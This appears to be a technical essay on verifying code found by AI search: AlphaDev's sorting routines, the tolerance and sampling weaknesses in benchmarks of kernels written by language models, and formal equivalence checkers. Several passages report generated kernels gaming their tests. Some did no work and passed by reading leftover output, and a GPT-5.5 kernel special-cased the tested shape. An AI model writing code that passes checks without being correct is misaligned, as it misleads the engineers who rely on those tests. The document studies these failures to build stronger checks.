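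Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, replaced AlphaDev's trial and error with a general method. They noticed that its fixed-size programs are ordinary sorting networks with some copying instructions removed. For each copy in a network, their software asks a solver whether an existing register is certain to hold the right number already. In the three-item case, the solver has to prove the following:

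if min(A, C) < B and B ≤ C, then A = min(A, C).

The first inequality describes the only case in which the copy matters. Together, the two inequalities give min(A, C) < C, so the minimum must be A. If the solver proves the statement, the software can remove the copy without testing the resulting program.

Their method matches AlphaDev's savings for most sizes up to eight items. It saves four instructions for seven items, compared with AlphaDev's two, and three for five items, compared with AlphaDev's four. In the five-item case, AlphaDev also reused a register from the initial reading of memory. They applied the method to networks with up to 128 inputs, far more than AlphaDev handled.

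They also proved that the solver needs to consider only 0s and 1s if the register is the one used in a particular earlier comparison. When they allowed other registers, checking only 0s and 1s often made a copy seem unnecessary, but the solver found a counterexample each time they then checked all integers.

### From assembly to C++

The LLVM library needed readable code that would work on several kinds of processor, so Mankowitz and colleagues translated the assembly programs for three, four and five items into equivalent C++. The test results for the assembly programs might not hold for the C++, because the translators could make a mistake and a compiler would turn the C++ into a new sequence of instructions, which might differ from the one AlphaDev had found.

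Translating the assembly programs into C++ could also change their speed. To sort five items, the AlphaDev team used a 43-instruction program instead of its shortest, which had 42, because the longer one led to more efficient C++. The team published the assembly programs with exhaustive tests. For the C++ versions, it reported benchmarks on three processor types and a review by LLVM's maintainers.

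The exhaustive tests are easy to repeat on the C++. The 13, 75 and 541 sequences still cover all the cases for three, four and five items, provided the source code only copies and compares them. One exception is the floating-point value "not a number", which doesn't fit any of the 13 patterns because it isn't less than, equal to or greater than any other value. The caller is responsible for keeping such values out of a C++ sort.

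These tests would prove less about the compiled code. A compiler may pick the smaller of two numbers using arithmetic, for example by subtracting one from the other. Subtraction works for 1, 2 and 3, but a careless version fails when the difference is too large to fit in a register. To rule this out, one has to trust the compiler or check its output.

The verifier in djbsort, a human-written library for sorting integers, checks the output. It starts from the compiled library and treats each array length separately:

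1. It unrolls the machine code into one long list of operations.
2. It uses a set of rewriting rules to reduce them to "take the smaller" and "take the larger".
3. It divides the result into parts that each merge two sorted lists, and tests each part.

A merge needs very few tests. Four test arrays are enough for a merge of three items with five. This is essential for long arrays, because even the zero-one principle would require 2¹⁰²⁴ tests for 1,024 items. The verifier checked four versions of the code at every length from 0 to 1,024, and all 4,100 checks succeeded. The run took 71 minutes on a large server.

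A new compiler can make the verifier reject correct code. On 32-bit ARM processors, the verifier initially rejected a routine for sorting two 64-bit integers because it had no rule for the way the compiler computed the smaller number. The developers had to add rules, and a mistaken rule could make the verifier accept incorrect code. Random tests could miss an error that affects only rare inputs, so the developers provide a script that checks the rules with a solver.

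### Routines with too many inputs to test

Short sorting routines are unusually easy to test completely because their inputs can be in so few relative orders. Arithmetic routines lack this advantage because their results depend on the numbers themselves. Testing a multiplication routine on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

AlphaDev also optimized a routine that decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The format writes small integers in fewer bytes than large ones, and the first bit of each byte indicates whether another byte follows. The number 300, for example, takes two bytes, 10101100 and 00000010. AlphaDev found a decoder that was about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but Mankowitz and colleagues tested its output on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses.

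The decoder reads up to five bytes, which allows about 1.1 trillion inputs. Testing them all would take about 18 minutes at a billion inputs per second. That is impractical for every candidate during the search but realistic for one finished decoder. Mankowitz and colleagues do not report that anyone ran such a test or put the decoder into use.

AlphaDev's hashing routine went into use. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that a program can use to find the matching record in a table. Sometimes two keys produce the same number, which is called a collision. The program then compares the keys themselves, so it still finds the right record but takes longer. A poor hash function therefore slows the program without producing wrong results, as long as it always gives the same number for the same key.

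*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that the new hash function was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes and was released in Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library, in 2023. Nobody can test all 2¹²⁸ keys of 16 bytes, and there is no single correct output to compare with, so engineers have to judge how evenly the function spreads keys and how often keys collide.

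The available details about those checks come from a weak source, a Hacker News comment by someone who claimed to have reviewed both the sorting and hashing work. By this account, AlphaDev replaced two multiplications with one multiplication and a bit rotation. The function spread keys well on real workloads and "almost passed" SMHasher, a widely used test suite for hash functions. The team decided the function was good enough to try in production and did not roll it back.

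Other commenters objected that SMHasher catches only common weaknesses. An attacker could slow down a server by choosing keys that collide. Some hash functions use a random seed, and their designers prove that any two keys are unlikely to collide, whichever keys an attacker picks. Another commenter replied that a faster function can be better for a hash table even if it causes slightly more collisions, and that benchmarking is the only way to find out which is faster in a real application.

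## Comparing outputs on sampled inputs: accelerator kernels written by language models

A kernel that multiplies large matrices has too many possible inputs to test them all, and because of rounding, a correct new version may not match the old one exactly. Engineers usually handle both problems by running the two versions on some random inputs and accepting the new one if the outputs are close. AlphaEvolve's search for faster attention code relied on this check, Meta's KernelEvolve uses a version of it, and so do most benchmarks of kernels written by language models. In 2026 several groups re-examined kernels that had passed and found that about 4% to 62% were wrong, depending on the collection and on what counts as wrong.

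### What counts as close

The usual rule compares the outputs number by number and requires

|new − old| ≤ atol + rtol × |old|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed allowance. The relative tolerance, rtol, gives larger numbers a larger allowance, which makes sense because rounding error grows with the size of the number. Most of these checks call a PyTorch function that applies the rule. According to PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, its default values are atol = 10⁻⁸ and rtol = 10⁻⁵. The numbers in PyTorch's own examples show what each term does:

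| Old | New | Difference | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.100001 | Pass |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ | Fail |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁸ | Pass |

For values near 10,000, almost all of the allowance comes from rtol. Near zero it comes from atol, so a result of 10⁻⁸ passes even when the correct value is 10⁻⁹. Dropping atol would make the test too strict, because a kernel that returned 10⁻¹² where the old one returned exactly 0 would fail.

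Kernel benchmarks use much looser tolerances than these defaults. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 problems in which a model must replace PyTorch code with faster code, originally set both tolerances to 0.01. It now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. With both tolerances at 0.01, a result that should be 1 can be off by 2%.

### What five random inputs can show

KernelBench tests each kernel on five random inputs of the same shape. A kernel that fails on 10% of inputs passes five independent tests with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Reducing that probability to below 5% would take 29 tests. A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs passes five tests 95% of the time, and reducing that to below 5% would take 299 tests.

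The evidence for running hundreds of tests is weak, even if the argument for it seems good. *KernelBench* (2025) reports an experiment that tested the same 100 generated kernels on five inputs and on 100 inputs. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. Fifty passed every test, 19 returned wrong values on every test, and the other 31 did not compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape.

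A likely reason is that each "input" is a whole array. KernelBench's current test for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, uses about 1.6 billion numbers at a time, so a fault that affected one number in a million would show up in every array. But none of those numbers is negative, so the test never checks whether the kernel replaces negative numbers with zero. Drawing more arrays from the same range would not help. Similarly, a kernel that fails only at an untested array shape will pass however many inputs the test uses.

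Some operations return nearly the same output whatever the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of averaging the output of a softmax. Softmax turns a row of n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n, and a kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/n passes. To find faults that the random tests had missed, the researchers took three generated kernels for each single-operation task, had the language model o3-mini suggest flaws and write tests for them, and checked the tests by hand. They concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

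A kernel can pass the test without computing anything. KernelBench ran the reference first, and the reference's output could remain in the chip's memory. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's maintainers, lists kernels that did no work and passed because the test read this leftover output. Filling the memory with "not a number" values before running the new kernel would expose this.

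### AlphaEvolve's attention code

A language model uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text, and FlashAttention is a widely used fast method for computing it. Google's engineers had written FlashAttention as a Pallas kernel, with JAX code around it to prepare the inputs and process the outputs. Google's compiler, XLA, translates this code through several intermediate forms, each with more detail about how the chip will run it. AlphaEvolve edited these forms directly. They are an awkward starting point because XLA's developers designed them for debugging and the compiler had already optimized the code heavily.

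The search lacked the tiling rule's protection, so Novikov and colleagues compared the outputs of every proposed edit with those of the unmodified code on randomized inputs. After the search, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the code around it became 15% faster.

This division of work is sensible because wrongly accepting a kernel in the middle of a search mostly wastes computing time. It probably helped that the search optimized a single configuration of a single model, since the experts had to consider every possible input value but not every input shape.

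How much to trust the result depends mainly on the experts, and Novikov and colleagues don't explain how the experts reached their conclusion. They also don't give the number of random inputs, the range of values or the tolerance. "Correct" presumably allows for rounding.

The AlphaEvolve paper says the model was in large-scale use, but it does not report that Google put the optimized attention code into production. It does report that the Borg and Gemini rules were deployed, so the attention code was probably still a demonstration in May 2025.

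### Tolerances larger than the answer

The outputs of a softmax over a row of 393,216 numbers add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. An absolute tolerance (atol) of 0.01 is roughly 4,000 times larger. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) showed in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that an array of zeros passes KernelBench's test on this problem. With the 16-bit tolerance, zeros pass on four of the 60 problems they examined, and they still pass on two of those four when the tolerance is 0.0001.

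Agarwal and colleagues noticed this weakness in the test because two of their own faulty kernels had passed it. One applied softmax to 1,024 numbers at a time instead of to the whole row. Each row then added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual numbers were still only about 0.001, so the kernel passed. They considered it their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times faster than PyTorch. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. Nobody had trained the models against this test, so the faults probably arose by accident. A search that rewarded speed would find such faults sooner.

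Their remedy is to measure the error against the size of the whole output:

relative error = ‖new − old‖ / ‖old‖,

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. They require less than 2%. An array of zeros scores 100%, and the kernel whose rows add up to 384 scores about 38,300%. This measure has a blind spot of its own, because one badly wrong number among a million barely changes the total. They therefore also require the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest output. Where an operation has a known property, such as softmax rows adding up to 1, they check that too.

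METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01 in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab then repaired many KernelBench tasks so that their outputs would be large enough relative to the tolerances. Agarwal and colleagues made the same mistake in the first draft of their own benchmark, where the largest output of one problem was 0.0125.

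Simply tightening the tolerance creates the opposite problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, estimate that the rounding error in a sum of N numbers grows roughly with √N. For a million 32-bit numbers, that gives about

1.2 × 10⁻⁷ × √1,000,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴,

which is already more than 0.0001. They used 0.001 instead. When they tried 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 95% to 71%. They attribute the drop to legitimate rounding in long sums, though a few of the rejected kernels may have had real faults.

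One can also base the tolerance on measured rounding error. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) runs the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on the same input. The difference between the two runs shows how sensitive the operation is to rounding. The tolerance is four times the 99th percentile of these differences. If the relative tolerance exceeds 0.001, *KernelAudit* gives no verdict on the kernel.

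Li and colleagues used these tolerances, together with a wider range of inputs, to recheck kernels that six existing test programs had accepted. All six used five trials, but their tolerances ranged from 0.01 to 0.00001. Three of them had no other safeguards against cheating, which makes them fairly easy to compare on the two main collections of generated kernels:

| Test program | Tolerance for 32-bit numbers | Accepted kernels with wrong outputs |
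|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 4.1% |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% |

Making the tolerance 100 times tighter cut the share of wrong kernels by more than half. Tightening it by another factor of ten had almost no effect, which suggests that most of the remaining faults don't appear on the inputs these programs use. One kernel gave the right answer on its first run and wrong answers on its second and third.

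The headline figures in *KernelAudit* are far higher, with 56% to 71% of accepted kernels failing on these collections. Most of them failed because they call an existing library routine when the task, as Li and colleagues interpret it, required new code. That is a serious problem for a benchmark of kernel-writing skill, but a company that only wants correct results may not mind. The six programs also wrongly rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

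### Values and shapes that nobody tried

*KernelBench-Verified*, from researchers at Meta and Stanford, adds three tests to each KernelBench problem, which multiply the ordinary input by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Zhang and colleagues had seven models write kernels for the problems. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the ordinary test but failed one of the added tests.

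GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel is the most blatant case. If the input has exactly the shape used in the test, the kernel returns it unchanged. This gives the right answer because the test's numbers are never negative, and the kernel appears to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. For any other shape, it runs a real ReLU, so testing new shapes would miss the fault. Changing the sign of the input while keeping its shape exposes the fault.

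Other faults look like ordinary programming mistakes. Many neural networks rescale groups of numbers using their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.5 often computed it with a shortcut:

variance = (average of the squares) − (square of the average).

Computing the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average is correct in exact arithmetic and saves a pass through the data, but rounding can make the result wrong. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the squares of 100, 101 and 102 round to 10,000, 10,200 and 10,400, which average 10,200. The square of the average, 101², also rounds to 10,200, so the shortcut gives a variance of 0. Subtracting the average first gives −1, 0 and 1, and the correct variance of about 0.67. In one GPT-5.5 kernel that used the shortcut, the error was below 0.0001 on the ordinary inputs and reached 0.236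 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied those inputs by 3.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the shapes unchanged because they consider specializing a kernel for fixed shapes a legitimate source of speed. A kernel written to always process 64 channels, for example, can unroll its loop and keep its intermediate results in registers.

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) varied the shapes instead. Sarkar assembled 24 small programs, 15 correct and nine with a deliberate bug of a kind that language models make. Some were real GPU kernels and others were stand-ins that ran on a CPU. The test used fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs to provoke failures. It generated 30 random cases for each program and number format, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and compared the results with a 64-bit reference. The test caught all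 nine bugs and passed all 15 correct programs. After Sarkar added one more pair of programs, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

One bug involved tail masking, the handling of empty positions when the data does not fill a whole block. Suppose a softmax kernel works on blocks of four and receives the row (0, 0, 0). Softmax divides each number's exponential by the sum of the exponentials, so the correct answer is 1/3 for each. The kernel should fill the empty fourth position with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, so that the sum stays at 3. If it uses 0 instead, whose exponential is 1, the sum becomes 4 and every answer is 1/4.

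Rows of 256 fill their blocks exactly, so this bug never appears at that size. In Sarkar's tests, it caused 13 failures in 30 random cases but none in ten cases with ordinary sizes. At the failure rate for random cases, a kernel with this bug would pass five tests with random shapes only about 6% of the time.

Another bug overwrote a running total instead of adding to it. In the earlier 4 × 4 multiplication, where the chip computed 17 and then added 53, a kernel with this bug would return 53 instead of 70. Its output would still be correct whenever a single step covered the whole sum.

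Several of the other bugs were wrong constants or missing steps, and the choice of input values can hide those too. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, and a test with only positive numbers can't detect a kernel that uses 0.1 instead. RMSNorm divides a row by the square root of its average square. On a million standard normal random numbers, the average square and its square root are both very close to 1, so a kernel that omits the square root passes. Multiplying the input by 3 makes the average square 9, and the kernel then divides by 9 instead of 3.

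Sarkar's experiment shows which kinds of bug a weak test can miss. It can't show how often real models produce them, as Sarkar acknowledges, because Sarkar planted the bugs. The weak test also seems weaker than KernelBench's in some respects. It passed a kernel for GELU, another common operation, that had lost a factor of 0.5. For an input of 1, that kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error that a tolerance of 0.01 would easily catch. The bugs that depend on shape are therefore the more convincing part of the result.

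A kernel specialized for one shape doesn't need tests at other shapes if the production model only ever uses that shape and the kernel stops with an error on any other, as the kernel in JAX's Blackwell tutorial does. Without that check, an engineer who later changes the model's layer sizes could get wrong results with no warning.

Even a good spread of input values and shapes can miss a fault if the output is an average. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that had passed all their tests and ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed that four were faulty. One of the four computed a loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, but matched the predictions with the wrong labels. The loss was an average over about a billion random pairs, so the mismatch hardly changed it. A much smaller input, or predictions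 that depended on the labels, would have revealed the mistake.

### Missing values, running totals and repeated runs

Some faults have little to do with the tolerance. When a calculation overflows or has no meaningful answer, floating-point arithmetic returns infinity or "not a number" (NaN). Engineers rely on these values spreading through later calculations to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but a kernel can accidentally stop the spread. For example, the standard maximum function on NVIDIA GPUs ignores a NaN and returns the other number. A ReLU kernel that uses this function turns NaN into 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Ordinary random test inputs contain no NaNs, so they can't expose the difference.

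Another fault is keeping a running total in too few bits. The common 16-bit floating-point format, fp16, can't represent 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048. If a kernel adds 4,096 ones in this format, its total gets stuck at 2,048. Good kernels read 16-bit inputs but keep the total in 32 bits. A test on short sums would not distinguish these kernels from faulty ones.

A kernel may also give different results each time it runs. The cause can be harmless, such as threads adding numbers in whatever order they finish, or a bug in which one thread reads a value before another has written it.

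*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) presents twelve tests for faults like these. Some need no tolerance, such as those that check whether NaNs and infinities appear in the same places as in the reference, or whether five runs give identical bytes. Shah and Shrestha applied ten of the tests to 2,638 kernels from a public dataset for training kernel-writing models. The dataset recorded a speedup for each kernel, which they took as a sign that the kernel had passed the dataset creators' checks. They found that 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one test. The table gives failure rates for some of the tests, each as a share of the kernels to which the test applied.

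| Fault | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replaces a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number | 34.2% |
| Wrong values on varied or extreme inputs | 23.6% |
| Fails at a new shape | 18.1% |
| Keeps a running total in 16 bits | 13.8% |
| Gives different outputs on repeated runs | 4.9% |

Their main figure is that 39.5% of the kernels are broken in a way that no choice of tolerance could excuse. An obvious objection is that their tests are merely stricter than everyone else's. They offer four answers:

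- Seven kernels of their own passed every test that applied to them.
- They added errors of known size to correct kernels and confirmed that each threshold they examined lay between harmless rounding and a real error, though one had a thin margin.
- Their copy of KernelBench's check agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels.
- They examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, eight wrong only under a strict tolerance, and seven outside the scope of the audit.

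The hand audit is the most relevant of these, but it supports a weaker claim than the headline. It confirms that many of the disputed kernels are broken, but about half of the sample was debatable or should not have been included. The seven passing kernels are less independent than they seem, because Shah and Shrestha had used six of them to set the tolerances. One also failed at first, and passed after they changed both the kernel and its reference. The agreement with KernelBench's code shows that they reproduced the looser check faithfully, but not whether the stricter one is reasonable.

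They also point out that KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 kernels that theirs rejected, and rejected only 14 that theirs accepted. In their view, a merely stricter checker would disagree in both directions. This seems backwards, because a stricter version of the same test would reject everything the looser one rejected and more, so nearly all the disagreements would go one way, as they did here.

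The 39.5% also depends heavily on the test with NaNs and infinities, without which it falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch operation should treat these values as PyTorch does. Their case is strong for training, where a kernel that hides a NaN can turn a visible failure into a silently damaged model. Matching PyTorch on these values matters less for a service whose inputs are always finite. One of the four faulty kernels that Zhang and colleagues confirmed multiplies a long row of numbers together and stops once the product reaches exactly 0, which is correct unless a later number is infinite or NaN.

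A second collection gave milder results. Of 213 kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs, 20.2% failed a test for reasons other than number format, mostly because they didn't work on inputs with new shapes. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs with the original shape. Both collections come from research projects, so neither rate measures how many faulty kernels companies have put into production.

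### Encryption kernels on TPUs

Tolerances are much less of a problem when the arithmetic is exact. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed it up. The calculations use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a test can check for exactly the right answer.

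They worked on two encryption schemes and tested them differently. TFHE encrypts single bits or small whole numbers. For each candidate, the test did the following:

1. It set up the encryption with parameters that provide 128-bit security, a standard level of protection.
2. It encrypted random inputs.
3. It ran the candidate on the encrypted data.
4. It decrypted the result and compared it with the known answer.

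CKKS encrypts lists of real or complex numbers. Here the test used fixed encrypted inputs and their expected encrypted outputs, which were hidden from the search so that a candidate couldn't store the answers.

Comparing encrypted outputs can reveal more than comparing decrypted ones. TFHE encryption adds a little random noise to each message, and decryption rounds it away. A kernel that slightly increased the noise could still give the right answer after one operation but fail after many. Gorantala and colleagues describe an additional test for searches that could also change the encryption parameters. It runs a long chain of operations to guard against parameter choices that cause decryption to fail.

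One of the operations looks up an answer in a table with three input bits, and the first tests did not cover every value in the table. The researchers changed the evaluator to check all of them, and they give this as an example of why a search needs thorough tests to stop it from exploiting the evaluator. Three bits have only eight combinations, so checking them all takes little computation. Each bit has an enormous number of possible encryptions, however, so the test still covers only a sample of them.

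The search found a 2.5-fold speedup for TFHE's most compute-intensive operation, and the largest part came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The numbers were already in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly but not 257. An earlier step guarantees that these numbers lie between 0 and 255, so the conversion was unnecessary. Like AlphaDev's swap move, the shortcut is safe only while that guarantee holds. If an engineer changed the earlier step to produce larger numbers, the kernel could start rounding them without reporting an error.

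Matching outputs also can't show that an encryption kernel is secure, because code can return the right answer and still leak information, for example through how long it takes to run. Gorantala and colleagues chose homomorphic encryption as a first case partly because the data stays encrypted throughout, and they checked any change to the encryption parameters with a standard tool for estimating security. A programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the original library. In principle, software could reduce the need for this review by proving that the old and new versions are equivalent, but Gorantala and colleagues describe this as an unsolved research problem for their kernels.

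## Proving that the new version matches the old: circuits and GPU kernels

Equivalence checking means proving by machine that two circuits or programs give the same output for every permitted input. Chip designers have relied on it for decades because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Researchers have only recently extended it to GPU kernels. It works for some of them and usually does not account for rounding.

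### How a solver compares two circuits

Suppose a circuit computes a × b + c, where a, b and c are two-bit numbers from 0 to 3. The largest product is 9, which takes four bits (1001 in binary), and the largest result is 12, which also fits in four bits. A cautious engineer might still make the result five bits wide, because adding 3 to a four-bit number can overflow into a fifth bit, as 15 + 3 = 18 does. Here the fifth bit is always 0, and removing it would save area and power.

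To check this change, a tool does the following:

1. It connects both circuits to the same inputs and leaves every input bit unknown.
2. It adds a comparison that outputs 1 if the results differ in any bit, counting the missing fifth bit as 0.
3. It asks a solver for input values that make the comparison output 1.

The two circuits could differ only in the fifth bit. The old circuit sets that bit only if the product's top two bits are both 1, because c is too small to cause an overflow otherwise. The top bit is 1 only when a and b are both 3, so both must end in 1 in binary. The next bit is 1 only when at least one of them ends in 0. These conditions contradict each other, so the solver finds no input on which the circuits differ. The proof covers all 64 inputs without running either circuit.

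If c had three bits, the solver would instead return the counterexample a = 3, b = 3, c = 7. Here a × b + c is 16, but the four-bit circuit would output 0.

Testing all sixty-four inputs is easy, but the same method also works on circuits with far too many inputs to test. Large multipliers are difficult for solvers, so tools usually look for matching signals inside the two circuits and prove them equal piece by piece. This works well for small changes because they leave most of the circuit the same.

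The proof covers only the inputs the engineer permits. If the engineer tells the tool that c never exceeds 3 and another part of the chip sends 7, the chip fails even though the proof is valid. A proof of equivalence also can't reveal mistakes in the old circuit.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve made a change of this kind to a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Novikov and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function, and it found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

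TPU designers validated the rewrite, and Google integrated it into a TPU then in preparation. In the paper's acknowledgements, Novikov and colleagues thank four people for verifying and validating the results in the TPU design. They also say the final proposal had to pass "robust verification methods", and Google DeepMind repeats the phrase in its announcement, but neither names a method. Equivalence checking is the obvious choice for a change like this, and Google probably used it, but nothing published confirms that.

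Synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into logic gates, later found the same improvement independently. This supports the view that the bits were unnecessary, but it also means the chip would probably have gotten the saving without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues present the benefit as finding the improvement earlier in the design process, and they don't report how much area or power it saved.

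In a May 2026 announcement, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that a circuit design from AlphaEvolve was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. The announcement doesn't say whether this was the 2025 change. It may well have been a different circuit, because the 2025 change was a simple rewrite that standard tools also found, which doesn't sound counterintuitive. The announcement also doesn't name any checks on the design. A formal proof would be especially useful for a counterintuitive design, because reviewers are more likely to misjudge it.

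### Data races

GPU kernels are harder to compare than circuits like the one above because a kernel uses thousands of threads, which the hardware may run in almost any order.

A kernel can use two threads to compute the softmax of two numbers, x and y. Thread 0 stores eˣ in shared memory and thread 1 stores eʸ. Both threads then wait at a barrier, an instruction that no thread can pass until all of them have reached it. After the barrier, each thread adds the two stored numbers and divides its own number by the sum.

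Without the barrier, thread 0 might read the second number before thread 1 has stored it. This is called a data race. Two threads use the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first, so the result depends on timing.

Tests are bad at finding data races because the threads may happen to run in a safe order every time on the test machine. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 300-line matrix multiplication kernel missing one barrier. One thread can overwrite part of a tile while another is still reading it, yet the kernel could pass every test on a given GPU. A later GPU or compiler could change the timing and expose the bug.

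### Volta: comparing the formulas

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, which checks whether two kernels are equivalent by running both on symbols instead of numbers. Volta works on PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's compiler translates GPU code into.

For the softmax kernel, Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches the barrier, then thread 1, and records every read and write. If two threads touch the same location without a barrier between them, and at least one access is a write, Volta reports a race. If every thread is stuck waiting, it reports a deadlock. Otherwise it continues to the end and obtains a formula for each output. The first output is

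eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

FlashAttention uses a different method, which reads the numbers one at a time and keeps track of the largest so far. With m as the larger of x and y, its formula for the same output is

eˣ⁻ᵐ / (eˣ⁻ᵐ + eʸ⁻ᵐ).

Volta can compare the two fractions by multiplying each numerator by the other fraction's denominator. Both products expand to e²ˣ⁻ᵐ + eˣ⁺ʸ⁻ᵐ, so the formulas are equal for every x and y.

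Volta runs the threads in only one order. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order finishes without a race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas. They checked the central step of the proof in Agda, a proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof).

They also proved that the comparison of formulas gives a definite answer. Subtracting one formula from the other and clearing fractions leaves a sum of the form

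p₁eʰ¹ + p₂eʰ² + … + pₙeʰⁿ,

where the p's and h's are polynomials in the inputs and no two exponents are the same. The sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Roughly speaking, if the inputs grow in a suitable direction, one exponential outgrows the others, and they can't cancel it. Volta therefore only has to collect matching terms and see whether anything is left.

A checker is sound if every pair of kernels it accepts as equivalent really is equivalent, and complete if it accepts every equivalent pair. No checker can be both for all programs, so Driscoll and colleagues proved both properties for a restricted class. In this class, the number of threads and the sizes of the arrays must be fixed in advance, and the data must not affect which instructions run or which memory locations they use.

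Many machine learning kernels meet these conditions, including matrix multiplication, convolution and attention. Kernels that pick the largest values from a list do not, because their next step depends on comparisons between data values. The completeness proof covers formulas built from addition, multiplication and exponentials, but not exponentials inside other exponentials. Volta can't handle square roots, which RMSNorm uses.

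Within these limits, Volta works well on realistic code. It proved the correctness of a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds, and of three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also proved three FlashAttention kernels equivalent to a plain version in less than three minutes each. For those three, Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could not determine whether even one output number matched.

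Volta also rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they rely on groups of threads staying in step without a barrier, which newer GPUs no longer guarantee. In Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large language models, Volta found two races that developers had already reported and fixed, and none in the repaired versions.

A GPU divides a kernel's work among groups of threads called thread blocks, and each block computes one part of the output. Volta's main weakness is that it compares only the two kernels' first blocks and assumes that the rest behave the same way. This is risky at the edges of an array, where a tail-masking bug can make the last block wrong even though the first is correct. Driscoll and colleagues point out that Volta could check the other blocks separately, though this might take too much computation for very large models.

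### LARK: language models write the proofs

LARK covers all the thread blocks and compares a kernel with the original PyTorch operation instead of with another kernel. Its proofs are too long and varied for a fixed procedure like Volta's, so language models write them, and Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks them. Lean relies on a small trusted core, and other people can export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

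For each kernel, the process has four steps:

1. A fixed program translates the kernel into Lean. It then converts the translation back into text and stops unless the text matches the original exactly.
2. The same program works out which memory locations each thread uses and generates proofs that no two threads conflict. If it can't do this for some location, a language model tries.
3. A language model regroups the kernel's long list of operations into loops and larger segments, and proves that this doesn't change what the kernel does.
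4. A language model proves that the regrouped version computes the same result as the PyTorch operation.

The regrouping makes the last proof manageable. In a matrix multiplication, for example, the model can prove that the running total equals the sum of the products so far after every step. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, that sum is 17 after the first step and 70 after the second. If this equality is true at the start and each step keeps it true, it is true at the end, however many steps there are.

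When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the errors and tries again. A mistake by the model therefore leads to a failed proof rather than a false guarantee. The task also fixes the statement to be proved before the kernel exists, so the model can't substitute an easier one.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested LARK on 12 simple kernels, each written in three languages. With the language model GLM 5.3, LARK proved ten of the kernels correct in PTX, ten in AMD's HIP and nine in NVIDIA's CUDA. With Claude Opus 5.5, it proved all five fused kernels correct; these combine several operations, such as those in attention. In every failed case, the model stopped before finding a proof or ran out of attempts or budget, so a missing proof doesn't mean that the kernel is wrong.

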